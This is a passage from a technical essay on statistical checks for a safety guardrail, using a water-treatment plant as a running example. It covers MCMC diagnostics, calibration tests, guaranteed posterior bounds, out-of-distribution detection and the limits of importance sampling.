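Amortised inference uses a trained network, so it produces no chains to compare. Variational inference stops when the fit stops improving. This shows that it has found the best distribution it can within its family, but that distribution may still be far from the posterior.

Simulation-based calibration, or SBC, tests such methods on simulated data. The software draws an explanation θ′ from the prior, simulates data D′ from it, runs the inference on D′ to get many posterior draws θ″, and records the share of them that fall below θ′:

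u = P(θ″ < θ′ | D′)

Both θ′ and θ″ should be draws from the same posterior, so over many repetitions u should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A pile-up at one end shows bias, and a pile-up at both ends shows overconfidence.

A network that ignores its input and always returns the prior can pass this test, because every parameter looks perfectly calibrated. At the water plant, such a network would put the chance of a faulty sensor at 0.1% every hour, even in the hour when the correct figure is 2%. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend repeating the test on the log-likelihood, which exposes this failure because it depends on the data as well as the parameters.

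A more basic limitation is that SBC averages over all the data the prior allows. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and a failure in a small region may hardly affect the total. Only about 1 in 1,000 simulated hours at the plant includes a faulty sensor, so SBC could miss a network that handles those hours badly. The average can help engineers decide whether to install the network, but it can't serve as a trigger. A trigger has to distinguish cases where the inference works from cases where it fails, and the SBC result stays the same from hour to hour, whatever the sensor shows.

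Posterior SBC makes the test specific to the data at hand. It draws θ′ from the posterior for the actual data D instead of from the prior, simulates further data D′, and runs the inference again on D and D′ together:

u = P(θ″ < θ′ | D, D′)

If the inference is correct, u is again evenly spread, because updating on D and then D′ gives the same posterior as updating on both at once. Säilynoja and colleagues tested this on a model of 50 groups with five measurements each, where the sampler failed in a small region. Ordinary SBC missed the failure even with many repetitions, but posterior SBC found it. In a predator-prey model, ordinary SBC detected a problem with data that the prior allowed, but posterior SBC found no such problem for the data actually observed.

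The test starts from the posterior it is checking, so it could miss a bias that persists when data are added. For example, a network whose output never includes a faulty sensor could remain consistent with or without the extra data. Säilynoja and colleagues think a biased method is very unlikely to stay consistent as more data come in.

In the local classifier two-sample test, engineers train a classifier to distinguish simulated data paired with the parameter values that produced them from simulated data paired with values drawn from the network. For a new case, the software gives the classifier the actual data paired with the network's draws, and the network passes if the classifier can do no better than chance. According to *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024), passing would be both necessary and sufficient for accuracy if the classifier were perfect, but in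 practice the result can depend heavily on the classifier's design, its calibration and the amount of simulated data. A classifier too weak to detect the difference will pass a bad network.

When the software can calculate the likelihood, there is a simpler option. Many networks also report the probability density q(θ | D) of each draw. The software can then treat the network as the convenient distribution in importance sampling, with weights

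P(D | θ) P(θ) / q(θ | D)

and apply k-hat to them. The same works for variational inference. Li and colleagues note that networks usually learn from an objective that makes them spread too widely when they are wrong, which reweighting can often correct. Variational inference usually has the opposite tendency and settles on one mode. That is worse for the plant, since no weight can restore an explanation that is missing from the draws.

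The checks differ in how much they add to the time before a decision.

| Check | Specific to this case? | Extra work for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat, ESS and divergences | Yes | Several chains instead of one, in parallel |
| ESS of the weights, k-hat | Yes | One likelihood calculation for each draw |
| SBC | No, an average | None, but many inferences in advance |
| Posterior SBC | Yes | Many simulations, each with a new inference |
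| Local classifier test | Yes | A pass through a classifier trained in advance |

Posterior SBC is quick with a network, though Li and colleagues note that the network must have learned to handle inputs about twice the usual size. With Markov chains, it would require repeated runs of a computation that may already take all the available time. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reweighting took between 0.06 and 3 seconds for each dataset it resolved, and Markov chains took between 4 and 57 seconds.

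### From a diagnostic to a trigger

Statistical software often reports R-hat and ESS for every parameter. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression*, a 2026 simulation study of a statistical package for environmental health, applies a typical rule, flagging a parameter if its R-hat is above 1.01 or if its bulk or tail ESS is below 400. A guardrail needs to apply the same test to the probability of harm, because chains can disagree about that probability even when they agree about everything else.

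Suppose the water plant runs four chains of 1,000 draws. Three never reach the faulty-sensor explanation, and the fourth spends 8% of its time there. The average is 2%, which happens to be right. R-hat may be 1.00 for a parameter that has nothing to do with the sensor, such as how quickly the disinfectant decays in the pipes. But R-hat for harm, coded as 1 in harmful draws and 0 in the others, is 1.04, which fails the check. Vehtari and colleagues use this kind of yes-or-no coding to check how well chains estimate a tail probability. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea by calculating an R-hat for each quantile of a distribution, which catches some failures that the standard versions miss.

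If no chain includes a draw in which the sensor is faulty, harm is 0 in every draw. The within-chain and between-chain variances are then both zero, so R-hat is 0/0, which is undefined. The environmental-health study reasonably ignores an undefined R-hat for a parameter fixed in its model. At the plant, harm is constant only because no draw was harmful, so the software has to treat an undefined R-hat as a failure.

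Applied strictly, this rule would stop the plant even when the higher dose is safe. After two manual tests have confirmed the low reading, the chance of a faulty sensor is about 2 in a million, so even correct chains will almost never include a sample in which the sensor is faulty.

One solution is to stop sampling the explanation and add up the possibilities exactly. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, describe the standard method for mixture models, in which each observation comes from one of several hidden processes. A sampler that jumps between processes can become trapped, because N observations and K processes allow Kᴺ combinations. If the observations are independent given the other parameters, the software can instead sample only those parameters and calculate the probability of each process directly. At the plant, each draw would contain values for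 the level of demand and the decay rate, written θ below, and from them the software would calculate

P(fault | θ, D) = P(fault) P(D | fault, θ) / Σ P(z) P(D | z, θ)

where z runs over the possible explanations. Each draw now contributes a small probability of harm, such as 2 in a million, instead of a yes or no. R-hat is defined, and no chain can overlook the faulty sensor. The chains can still fail to explore demand and decay properly, but R-hat can detect that.

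When adding up the possibilities is too hard, the plant can use importance sampling to oversample the dangerous one. In this simple example, if it draws half of its explanations from the faulty-sensor case and uses weights to correct for the oversampling, 10,000 draws are enough to estimate a risk of 2 in a million to within about 2% of its value. This works only for dangers that the engineers have thought of.

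A third possibility is to count. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), which checks the stability of simulated fluid flows, applies to posterior draws the same kind of bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use for labelled cases. If N independent draws are all harmless, the probability of harm is at most ε with confidence 1 − β once

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ε

For a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, this takes about 3,000 draws. The plant's limit would take about 30,000, or 69,000 at 99.9% confidence. The draws are simulated, so the plant does not have to wait for real decisions. After one manual confirmation, when the risk is still twice the limit, 30,000 draws would contain about six harmful ones, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. After the second confirmation, the chance of seeing none is 94%. The bound accounts only for chance variation in the draws. If the sampler cannot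 reach the faulty-sensor explanation, taking more draws does not make the bound more reliable.

The trigger also needs a time limit, and running out of time has to count as a failure. Otherwise the plant would raise the dose whenever the inference was slow, and difficult cases are often the slow ones. With one minute to set the dose, the rule could be:

1. Run the network and calculate the importance weights. Release the higher dose if k-hat is below its limit and the estimated probability of harm plus three standard errors is below 1 in 10,000.
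2. Otherwise, escalate to four Markov chains from scattered starting points, and stop them after 45 seconds.
3. Release the dose if R-hat is at most 1.01 and ESS at least 400, for harm and for every parameter, with no divergences, and if the harm estimate plus three standard errors is below the limit.
4. In every other case, including a crash, an undefined value or an unfinished chain, hold the last verified dose.

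Now suppose that both manual tests have confirmed the low reading. The network returns 2,000 draws, but one of them holds 30% of the weight, so the ESS can be at most about 11. K-hat is 0.9, and the plant escalates. After 40 seconds, the chains give a risk of 2.1 in a million with a standard error of 0.1. The R-hat for harm is 1.003 and every other check passes, so the plant raises the dose. If one chain had lagged and R-hat had been 1.06, the plant would have held the old dose, even though the estimate was nearly 50 times smaller than the limit. Abstaining might well have been unnecessary in that case, but the plant could not have treated the estimate as evidence of safety because the chains disagreed.

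Li and colleagues built such a cascade, which starts with a network, falls back to reweighting, and then to Markov chains. If the chains also fail, Li and colleagues recommend running them longer or revising the model. A statistician can do that, but a controller with 15 seconds left doesn't have time and has to abstain.

### Guaranteed bounds

Some probabilistic programming tools compute lower and upper bounds that provably contain the posterior probability. If the upper bound on the probability of harm is below the limit, the system can act, and if the lower bound is above the limit, the action is too risky. If the limit falls between the two bounds, the system can tighten them or abstain. Level 9 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers requires this kind of sound upper bound.

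GuBPI, a tool from Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, gets such bounds by running a program on ranges instead of single numbers. It divides the possible values of each random choice into intervals and calculates the smallest and largest weight that each combination could have. Suppose this shows that the total weight of the harmless explanations at the water plant is between 0.045 and 0.053, and that of the faulty sensor between 0.0009 and 0.0011. The probability of harm is then at most

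0.0011 / (0.0011 + 0.045) = 2.4%

and at least 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.053), or 1.7%. Finer intervals bring the bounds closer together. Coarse intervals give wide bounds but never false ones, so a plant that runs out of time may abstain unnecessarily but will not approve a dose because of an error in the inference.

Beutner and colleagues used GuBPI's bounds to check inference on a puzzle about a lost pedestrian, who wanders at random until reaching home. The problem is to infer the starting point from the distance walked, as measured by a pedometer. Importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave clearly different answers. GuBPI's bounds, which took 84 minutes to compute, proved that the Hamiltonian answer was wrong. Apparently, the software assumed, without documenting it, that every run of the program makes the same number of random choices. In another example, the distribution has two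 modes, and Markov chain methods usually find only one. GuBPI bounded the whole distribution in 39 seconds.

Adding a second dimension to that two-mode example raised the running time from 39 seconds to 4 hours. The number of paths and intervals grows exponentially with the number of random choices, and Beutner and colleagues say the tool generally struggles with high-dimensional models. They recommend it mainly for testing inference software. For small programs, the tool can be precise enough for a strict limit. In one benchmark without observed data, it took 67 seconds to bound a probability between 0 and 0.0001.

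Later tools are faster or cover more kinds of program, though each has restrictions. Wang and Fu (2023), in *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, replace the intervals with polynomials that bound the program's behaviour. Their method handles continuous quantities and unlimited loops, and produces bounds at least as tight as GuBPI's in less time. Diabolo, from Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, follows each loop for a fixed number of passes and adds the remaining probability to the upper bound. If a loop has an even chance of ending at each pass, less than 1 in 10,000 of the probability remains after 14 passes. This simple method always gives an answer, but Diabolo accepts only whole numbers from zero upwards and no continuous distributions, so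 a plant would have to round its sensor readings. A second method in the same tool gives tighter bounds, but it requires solving systems of polynomial inequalities and does not scale to very large programs.

Plant operators may need to know whether the water will stay safe all day, not only at one moment. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, bound the probability of such statements about whole runs of a program, given the system's observations. They tested five small programs on a 32-core workstation, where bounding a single property took between 17 minutes and 8 hours. Some bounds were too loose to be useful to a guardrail. For example, the certified range for a posterior probability estimated by simulation as 0.40 was 0.26 to 0.71.

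Exact inference would be better still, and it now works on more kinds of programs. Beutner and colleagues noted in 2022 that the exact tools of the time could not handle recursive programs. *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026) presents SLICE, which converts some continuous programs, including recursive ones, into finite ones that existing solvers can answer exactly. It divides a continuous quantity into intervals and calculates the probability of each. If a program only checks whether the disinfectant is above or below certain levels, the conversion loses nothing, because the program never uses the precise level.

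The bounding tools are therefore still far from handling the programs with thousands of random choices that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, and most are too slow for a decision that must be made within a minute. A plant with a small program could calculate bounds in advance for each range of sensor readings and store them in a table. The trigger would then only have to look up the relevant bounds. But the bounds would apply only to the program as written. If the program assumed the usual strength of disinfectant and the plant received a double-strength delivery, the table could still list a harmful dose as safe.

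## How can a system tell that a query lies outside what its model covers?

The double-strength delivery puts a query out of support because the plant's program contains no explanation for it. A query can also be out of support because its data are unlike the data engineers used to train a network, or because nobody has observed the effects of the proposed action.

### Unfamiliar data, missing explanations and untried actions

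Amortised inference can fail on data unlike those used to train the network. Suppose engineers trained the plant's network on simulated hours with water between 5 and 20°C, and snowmelt then brings water at 2°C. The program's equations may still hold, but the network has to extrapolate. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Markov chain that converges returns the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the model, even if the model is poor. A network can instead return numbers that no Bayesian update of the model would produce.

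*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a network's posterior drifts from one computed with Markov chains, using a model of how quickly people make simple choices. The discrepancy between the two posteriors was 0.25 on data simulated from the model, and it rose to 2.66 when fast guesses made up 10% of the reaction times.

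A missing explanation is a fault in the model. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Even an exact posterior can then mislead, because Bayes' rule only compares the explanations in the model. Suppose the double-strength disinfectant makes the sensor reading jump and then collapse, and the controller responds with a higher proposed dose. Rising demand would produce this pattern one time in a million, and a faulty sensor one time in a billion. With the usual priors of 10% and 0.1%, prior times likelihood is 10⁻⁷ for demand and 10⁻¹² for the sensor. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 1 in 100,000 probability of a faulty sensor, so the guardrail releases the higher dose.

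The arithmetic is correct, but rescaling removed the warning that the products added up to only about 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.05 for the low reading in the original example. Hendrickx and colleagues treat a missing explanation as grounds for ambiguity rejection, not novelty rejection, because the case itself may look familiar.

With an untried action, the posterior can mislead even if the data are ordinary and the true explanation is in the model. Suppose the plant has never dosed above 2 milligrams per litre. The program contains two theories, one in which higher doses are harmless and one in which any dose above 3 milligrams loosens metal deposits in old pipes. Both make the same predictions for every dose the plant has tried, so their likelihoods cancel:

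P(τ₁ | D) / P(τ₂ | D) = P(τ₁) / P(τ₂)

If the engineers gave the harmful theory a prior of 1 in 100,000, its posterior is still 1 in 100,000 after ten years of data. The guardrail would allow a 4-milligram dose based on that guess.

A controller can check for this problem by comparing the posterior and prior probabilities of the theories that disagree about the action. If the probabilities haven't changed, the data contain no evidence about which theory is right. Kühmichel and colleagues describe a related method, sensitivity analysis, which repeats the inference under different priors. Here, a prior of 1 in 1,000 would put the probability of harm at ten times the plant's limit. But neither method can test a harmful theory that the engineers left out of the model.

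### Comparing the data with simulations

Schmitt and colleagues found that posteriors from a wrong model can look legitimate, which is a reason to test the data directly. A prior predictive check compares the actual data with data simulated from the model. The guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which engineers plot a histogram of each summary statistic of the simulated data and see whether the actual value falls within the histogram's range. This is quick but can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. A more thorough check estimates the probability density of the simulated data and flags the actual data if their density is exceptionally low.

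When the software can calculate the likelihood, it can instead estimate the evidence, which is the total that rescaling discards. The average of the importance weights before rescaling is such an estimate, so the plant's network already provides what is needed. Any particular long series of readings is improbable, so the software has to compare a value of 10⁻⁷ with the evidence for simulated hours to interpret it.

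Li and colleagues put a different test at the start of their cascade, to decide whether to accept the network's posterior or pass the case to importance sampling. The software reduces a dataset y to a short list of summary statistics s(y), which either come from the network or rely on expert knowledge. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance

D(y) = √( (s(y) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s(y) − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the summaries across the training datasets and Σ is their covariance matrix. This measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. Suppose the plant's two summaries are demand and disinfectant level, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of −0.8 because heavy demand usually lowers the level. An hour with demand at 1.5 and the level at −1.5 has a distance of 1.6. An hour with both at 1.5 has a distance of 4.7, although separate histograms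 would pass both hours.

The test flags a dataset if its distance is above the 95th percentile of the training distances, which is about 2.4 in this example if the summaries are Gaussian. By design, it flags 5% of ordinary datasets, or about eight false alarms a week at one decision an hour. In the cascade, a false alarm only leads to a slower calculation, so the rate can be fairly high. Each false alarm would have worse consequences at a plant that held its old dose after every alarm.

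Li and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a better posterior. The test is only meant to filter out the datasets most likely to cause trouble, those outside the ellipsoid that the training summaries define. For example, suppose the summaries are 60 sensor readings taken a minute apart, rescaled as before and, for simplicity, independent. An ordinary hour has a distance of around 7.7, because 60 small deviations add up. A sensor stuck at the average value has a distance of 0 and passes, even though no ordinary hour looks like that. If the readings are Gaussian, a density check would also pass it, because the density is highest at the average. Flagging unusually small distances as well as large ones would catch this failure.

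### Kernel tests

Schmitt and colleagues use a kernel test, which compares whole distributions. With x and x′ for simulated datasets, y and y′ for real ones, and κ for a similarity score that is high for close pairs and low for distant ones, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is given by

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)]

With a suitable κ, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test applies the formula to the network's summaries. The network's training includes an extra objective that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard Gaussian. The cut-off comes from comparing simulated datasets with one another, and Schmitt and colleagues also allow a false-alarm rate of 5%.

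The test is weaker when there is only one real dataset. Schmitt and colleagues tried it on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, using data from three altered versions of the model. With a single time series, the test detected the version without public interventions 99.8% of the time, the one without an observation model 79% of the time and the one without a stage for carriers 63% of the time. With five series, it detected all three almost every time. A plant that needs a decision every hour usually has only one series.

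The actual German data passed, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a single series from the version without carriers would also have passed 37% of the time.

MMD also does not reliably indicate the size of the error. In another experiment, a network learned to infer handwriting style from the digits 0 to 4, written in a narrow range of styles. The table shows some results from the version in which the network also received the digit's label.

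| Test images | MMD from the simulations | Error in the inferred style |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits and styles | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Familiar digits, extreme styles | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The digit 6 | 2.25 | 1.22 |
| The digit 9 | 2.47 | 0.69 |

MMD separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but the extreme styles produced a larger error than the digit 9 even though they were 15 times closer to the simulations. A controller can therefore use the test to raise an alarm, but not to decide how large a safety margin to add.

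### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on the cause. Escalating to a slower method works well for unfamiliar data, because that method can recover the model's posterior. If the model lacks the right explanation, however, Markov chains can converge on the plant's misleading 1 in 100,000, and the controller would treat the alarm as resolved. A guardrail should therefore clear such an alarm only if the evidence also looks ordinary. Otherwise the controller should abstain, since *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* points out that the size of the gap between data and simulations does not determine whether the posterior can be meaningfully corrected.

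None of these tests detects an untried action if the summaries describe only the sensor readings. The summaries must also include the proposed action, so that the software compares a dose of 4 milligrams in today's conditions with the doses on record in similar conditions. If the software flags the dose as untried, more computation cannot resolve the warning either, because the system lacks an observation of what the dose does.

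### Guarantees under arbitrary change

Novelty tests can have a known false-alarm rate, but that does not limit the errors among the cases they pass. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove such a limit for yes-or-no questions, for example whether a given dose is harmful in given conditions. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q, which can differ from P in any way. It returns a rule and a set of cases on which to apply it. The guarantee covers two quantities:

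error = probability, under Q, that the system acts and is wrong

rejection = probability, under P, that the system abstains

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 2ε and the rejection at most ε, where

ε = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is.

The limit on rejection applies to training cases rather than test cases because the system may have to reject every test case if all of them are unlike the training data. The rejection rate under the test distribution Q is at most the rate under the training distribution P plus the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn P into Q. If a change of water source makes 5% of hours unfamiliar and leaves the rest unchanged, the plant's system abstains in at most 5% + ε of hours.

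The learner needs unlabelled test examples because a learned rule will usually be wrong somewhere, and Q could consist of a single mistake repeated many times. One copy may look ordinary, but a batch of them forms an unusual cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues built such a batch by making near-copies of handwritten letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without using test images, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters but got the near-copies wrong. A simple method that compared unlabelled test images with training images rejected mostly the near-copies and was accurate on the rest.

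Their main algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a rule that fits all the training labels. It then looks for a rival rule that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees on many test examples. It rejects all cases on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rival is left. Few errors remain because the true rule also fits the training labels. If the first rule were still wrong on many accepted test cases, the true rule would be a rival, and the search would have continued. By contrast, El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of requiring unanimity abstains on every possible disagreement, including those that never arise in practice.

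For the plant, with d = 10 and a million examples, ε is about 3.4%. Lowering the error limit to 1 in 10,000 would require about 900 billion examples. Better algorithms cannot fully solve this, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules the number of examples must grow in proportion to 1/ε², compared with roughly 1/ε when training and test cases come from the same distribution.

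A plant that sets a dose every hour also has no batch of future readings. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some systems could run the algorithm afterwards, for example once a day, but by then the water may have reached the town. The plant could instead keep its old dose while it collects readings in the new conditions, since the readings don't need labels.

The guarantee also requires the true rule to be among the candidates and to stay the same. A double-strength delivery violates the second requirement, because a dose that was harmless yesterday becomes harmful under what appear to be the same conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues relax the first requirement by allowing the best candidate to be wrong in a share η of cases under both distributions. No method can then guarantee that its error rate and the share of familiar cases it rejects are both below √(η/8), which is 0.35% when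 η is 1 in 10,000. A plant that needs a lower error rate must be prepared to abstain in at least 0.35% of familiar hours, or about once every twelve days, which may be tolerable.

### Making the guarantees computable

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting candidate rule, which can be intractable even for simple sets of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid this by accepting or rejecting the whole test set. With high probability, their algorithm accepts if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, and its error on test cases is at most ε whenever it accepts.

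When the training inputs have a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, one such algorithm compares the means, variances and higher moments of the training and test inputs, and rejects the test set if they differ too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. So if the fitted polynomial is close to a good polynomial approximation of the true rule on the training inputs, it is also close to that approximation on the test inputs.

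Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that such tests can reject everything because of a tiny change. Their version tolerates a change about as large as the permitted error. They also give the first algorithms that reject individual cases and whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, again for simple training distributions.

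Rejecting whole test sets efficiently requires some assumption about the training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without any such assumption, an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets would yield an efficient method for rejecting individual cases. Researchers believe that efficiently rejecting individual cases is impossible even for halfspaces, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary.

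But the 2026 paper shows that halfspaces become tractable if the learner can request the correct answers for inputs it chooses before the test cases arrive. Engineers at the plant could test chosen doses on water samples in a laboratory, which would also provide evidence about doses the plant has never used.

### New in which respect?

In a rich world model, almost every situation is new in some respect. Suppose the plant's model tracks 20,000 independent quantities and has 10,000 hours of records. The chance that a given quantity reaches a new high or low in the next hour is 2 in 10,001, but the chance that at least one does is 98%. A controller that abstained whenever anything was new would almost never act.

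*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the dataset's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) replies that most test points are inside the hull when the coordinates are the activities of a network's last hidden layer, so whether a case is new depends on the features used to describe it. The paper also found that measures of closeness to the training data were better related to accuracy than being inside the hull was.

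A useful test has to measure novelty in the features that affect how much harm the novelty does. In one of Schmitt and colleagues' experiments, a network that had to infer two averages needed only two summaries. With those, the kernel test could not detect that the data had the wrong spread, but the estimates of the averages barely suffered. With four summaries, the test detected the wrong spread, but the estimates became less accurate.

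Features learned for one purpose may be useless for detecting something new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more novel than a familiar image only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. In larger networks, keeping only the most relevant features raised the equivalent score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting those features required examples of the novel images, and the best features for detecting one kind of novelty made the test worse at detecting others.

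The plant faces the same problem. The colour of a delivery drum has no effect on the water, but it matters if the supplier uses a different colour for the stronger product. Engineers can decide which features to monitor only if they have some model of what causes harm, but they need the test because that model may be incomplete.

Designers can reduce this dependence by choosing features that rest on weaker assumptions than the world model does. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that abstains on patients younger than those in its training data. Its designers could suspect that age might matter without having a complete model of the illness. At the plant, software could compare the volume of disinfectant leaving the tank with the amount measured in the water, allowing for the amount that normally reacts along the way. A double-strength delivery would cause a mismatch even if the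 program had no variable for strength. But the mismatch would appear only after the stronger disinfectant reached a working sensor.

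## Can a wrong posterior pass every check?

A wrong posterior can pass every check even when the readings look ordinary and the model contains the right explanation. Suppose all four Markov chains at the water plant start in the rising-demand explanation and can reach the faulty-sensor explanation only through combinations of values that the data make very improbable. Each chain explores demand and the decay rate thoroughly, but none reaches the faulty-sensor explanation, which holds 2% of the posterior probability. R-hat is close to 1 for both quantities, the effective sample size (ESS) is in the thousands, and the estimated probability of harm is zero.

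The plant's trigger would still block the higher dose, because harm is zero in every draw and an undefined R-hat counts as a failure. But a small change to the program removes that protection. Suppose the higher dose also does harm about 1 time in a million when the sensor works, because demand may suddenly drop, and this risk varies a little with the level of demand. The software calculates the risk for each draw, so R-hat for harm is now defined and close to 1. The estimated risk is 1 in a million, 20,000 times too low, and the plant raises the dose. Adding up the explanations exactly would prevent this error, but only for possibilities the engineers can list.

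### Chains that agree on the wrong answer

*MCMC Can See Can't See* demonstrates the problem on a distribution with two well-separated clusters of equal probability. Four chains start in the same cluster and take 20,000 steps each without leaving it, so they miss half the distribution. In 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2018) reports a similar result using a more stable version of R-hat and a much stricter threshold of about 1.0016. Five chains that started in one of two clusters passed after 4,100 steps.

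The reason is that the chains' errors have two parts:

average squared error = (shared error)² + average squared disagreement

R-hat responds only to the disagreement. If all four chains at the plant miss the faulty sensor, each underestimates the probability of a faulty sensor by 2 percentage points. The shared part is 4 and the disagreement is 0, so R-hat stays close to 1 even though the estimate is wrong. In the earlier example, where only one chain found the faulty sensor and spent 8% of its time there, the errors are −2, −2, −2 and +6. The combined estimate is exactly right, but the disagreement is 12, so R-hat triggers a warning.

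However many diagnostics we run, a wrong posterior can still pass them all. Each diagnostic compares averages of some function of the draws, so any finite list leaves other functions unchecked. For every such list, *MCMC Can See Can't See* constructs a chain that would eventually converge but passes every diagnostic at every finite time while its distribution is still wrong. Under assumptions about how smooth the error is, adding well-chosen diagnostics reduces the largest error that can go undetected, but never to zero.

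### Why a low variance can mislead

Even independent draws from the exact posterior can miss a rare harm by chance. Suppose an action does harm 1 time in 1,000, ten times the plant's limit, and the guardrail estimates this risk from 1,000 draws.

| Harmful draws | How often this happens | Estimated risk | Estimated standard error | Estimate plus three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
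| 1 | 37% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.3% | 0.17% | 0.8% |

The true standard error is 0.1 percentage points in every row, as large as the risk itself. But the software estimates it from the same draws as the risk, so when the risk estimate is too low, the estimated standard error is too low as well. In the first row the estimated variance is zero, so a safety margin of three standard errors is also zero. The guardrail would release this action 37% of the time.

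The earlier counting rule is safer because it needs no estimated variance. At the plant's limit, it requires about 30,000 harmless draws for 95% confidence. Those draws must still be independent and come from the exact posterior, which trapped chains cannot provide.

### How many draws importance sampling needs

The number of draws that importance sampling needs depends on how far its convenient distribution μ is from the posterior ν, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

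L = E[log ρ(Y)]

where Y is a draw from the posterior and ρ = ν/μ is the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the required number is roughly e^L, so it grows exponentially with the divergence. Let I(f) be the true average of a quantity f, and Iₙ(f) the estimate from n draws. If n = e^(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|Iₙ(f) − I(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ × ( e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ρ(Y) > L + t/2) )

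where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the posterior. If n = e^(L − t) instead, then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(Iₙ(1) ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log ρ(Y) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Here Iₙ(1) is the average weight, which should be 1. When log ρ(Y) usually stays close to its average L, both right-hand sides become small as t grows. Then somewhat more than e^L draws are enough, but with far fewer, the average weight is almost certainly too low.

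For example, suppose a statistician simulates sets of 100 fair coin tosses and reweights them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. L is 8.2, which gives about 3,700 sets. The number rises to 14 million for sets of 200 tosses and about 5 × 10³⁵ for sets of 1,000. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, a 2016 paper with a similar lower bound, notes that users can also reduce the divergence by tempering, which moves from one distribution to the other in stages.

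When harm is rare, the error in the estimated risk has to be small relative to the risk. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of their result for this case, which replaces the posterior in L with the posterior given that harm occurs. If the draws come straight from the posterior, this L is log(1/p), where p is the probability of harm. At the plant's limit, p is 1/10,000, so e^L is 10,000.

In practice nobody knows L, so software often stops sampling when the estimated variance of Iₙ(f) falls below a tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this test can pass whether or not the estimate is accurate. For every ε there is a sample size, at most ε⁻² × 2^(1 + ε⁻³), at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size works for every posterior, every sampling distribution and every f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1, but the number of draws needed for an accurate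 estimate can be arbitrarily large.

This theorem matters more in principle than in practice, since its bound on the sample size for ε = 0.1 is about 2 × 10³⁰³. But the coin example shows the same failure at ordinary sample sizes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws and was a misleading guide to the actual error. The theorem covers only the plain variance estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that the rescaled versions in common use have the same flaw, but have no proof.

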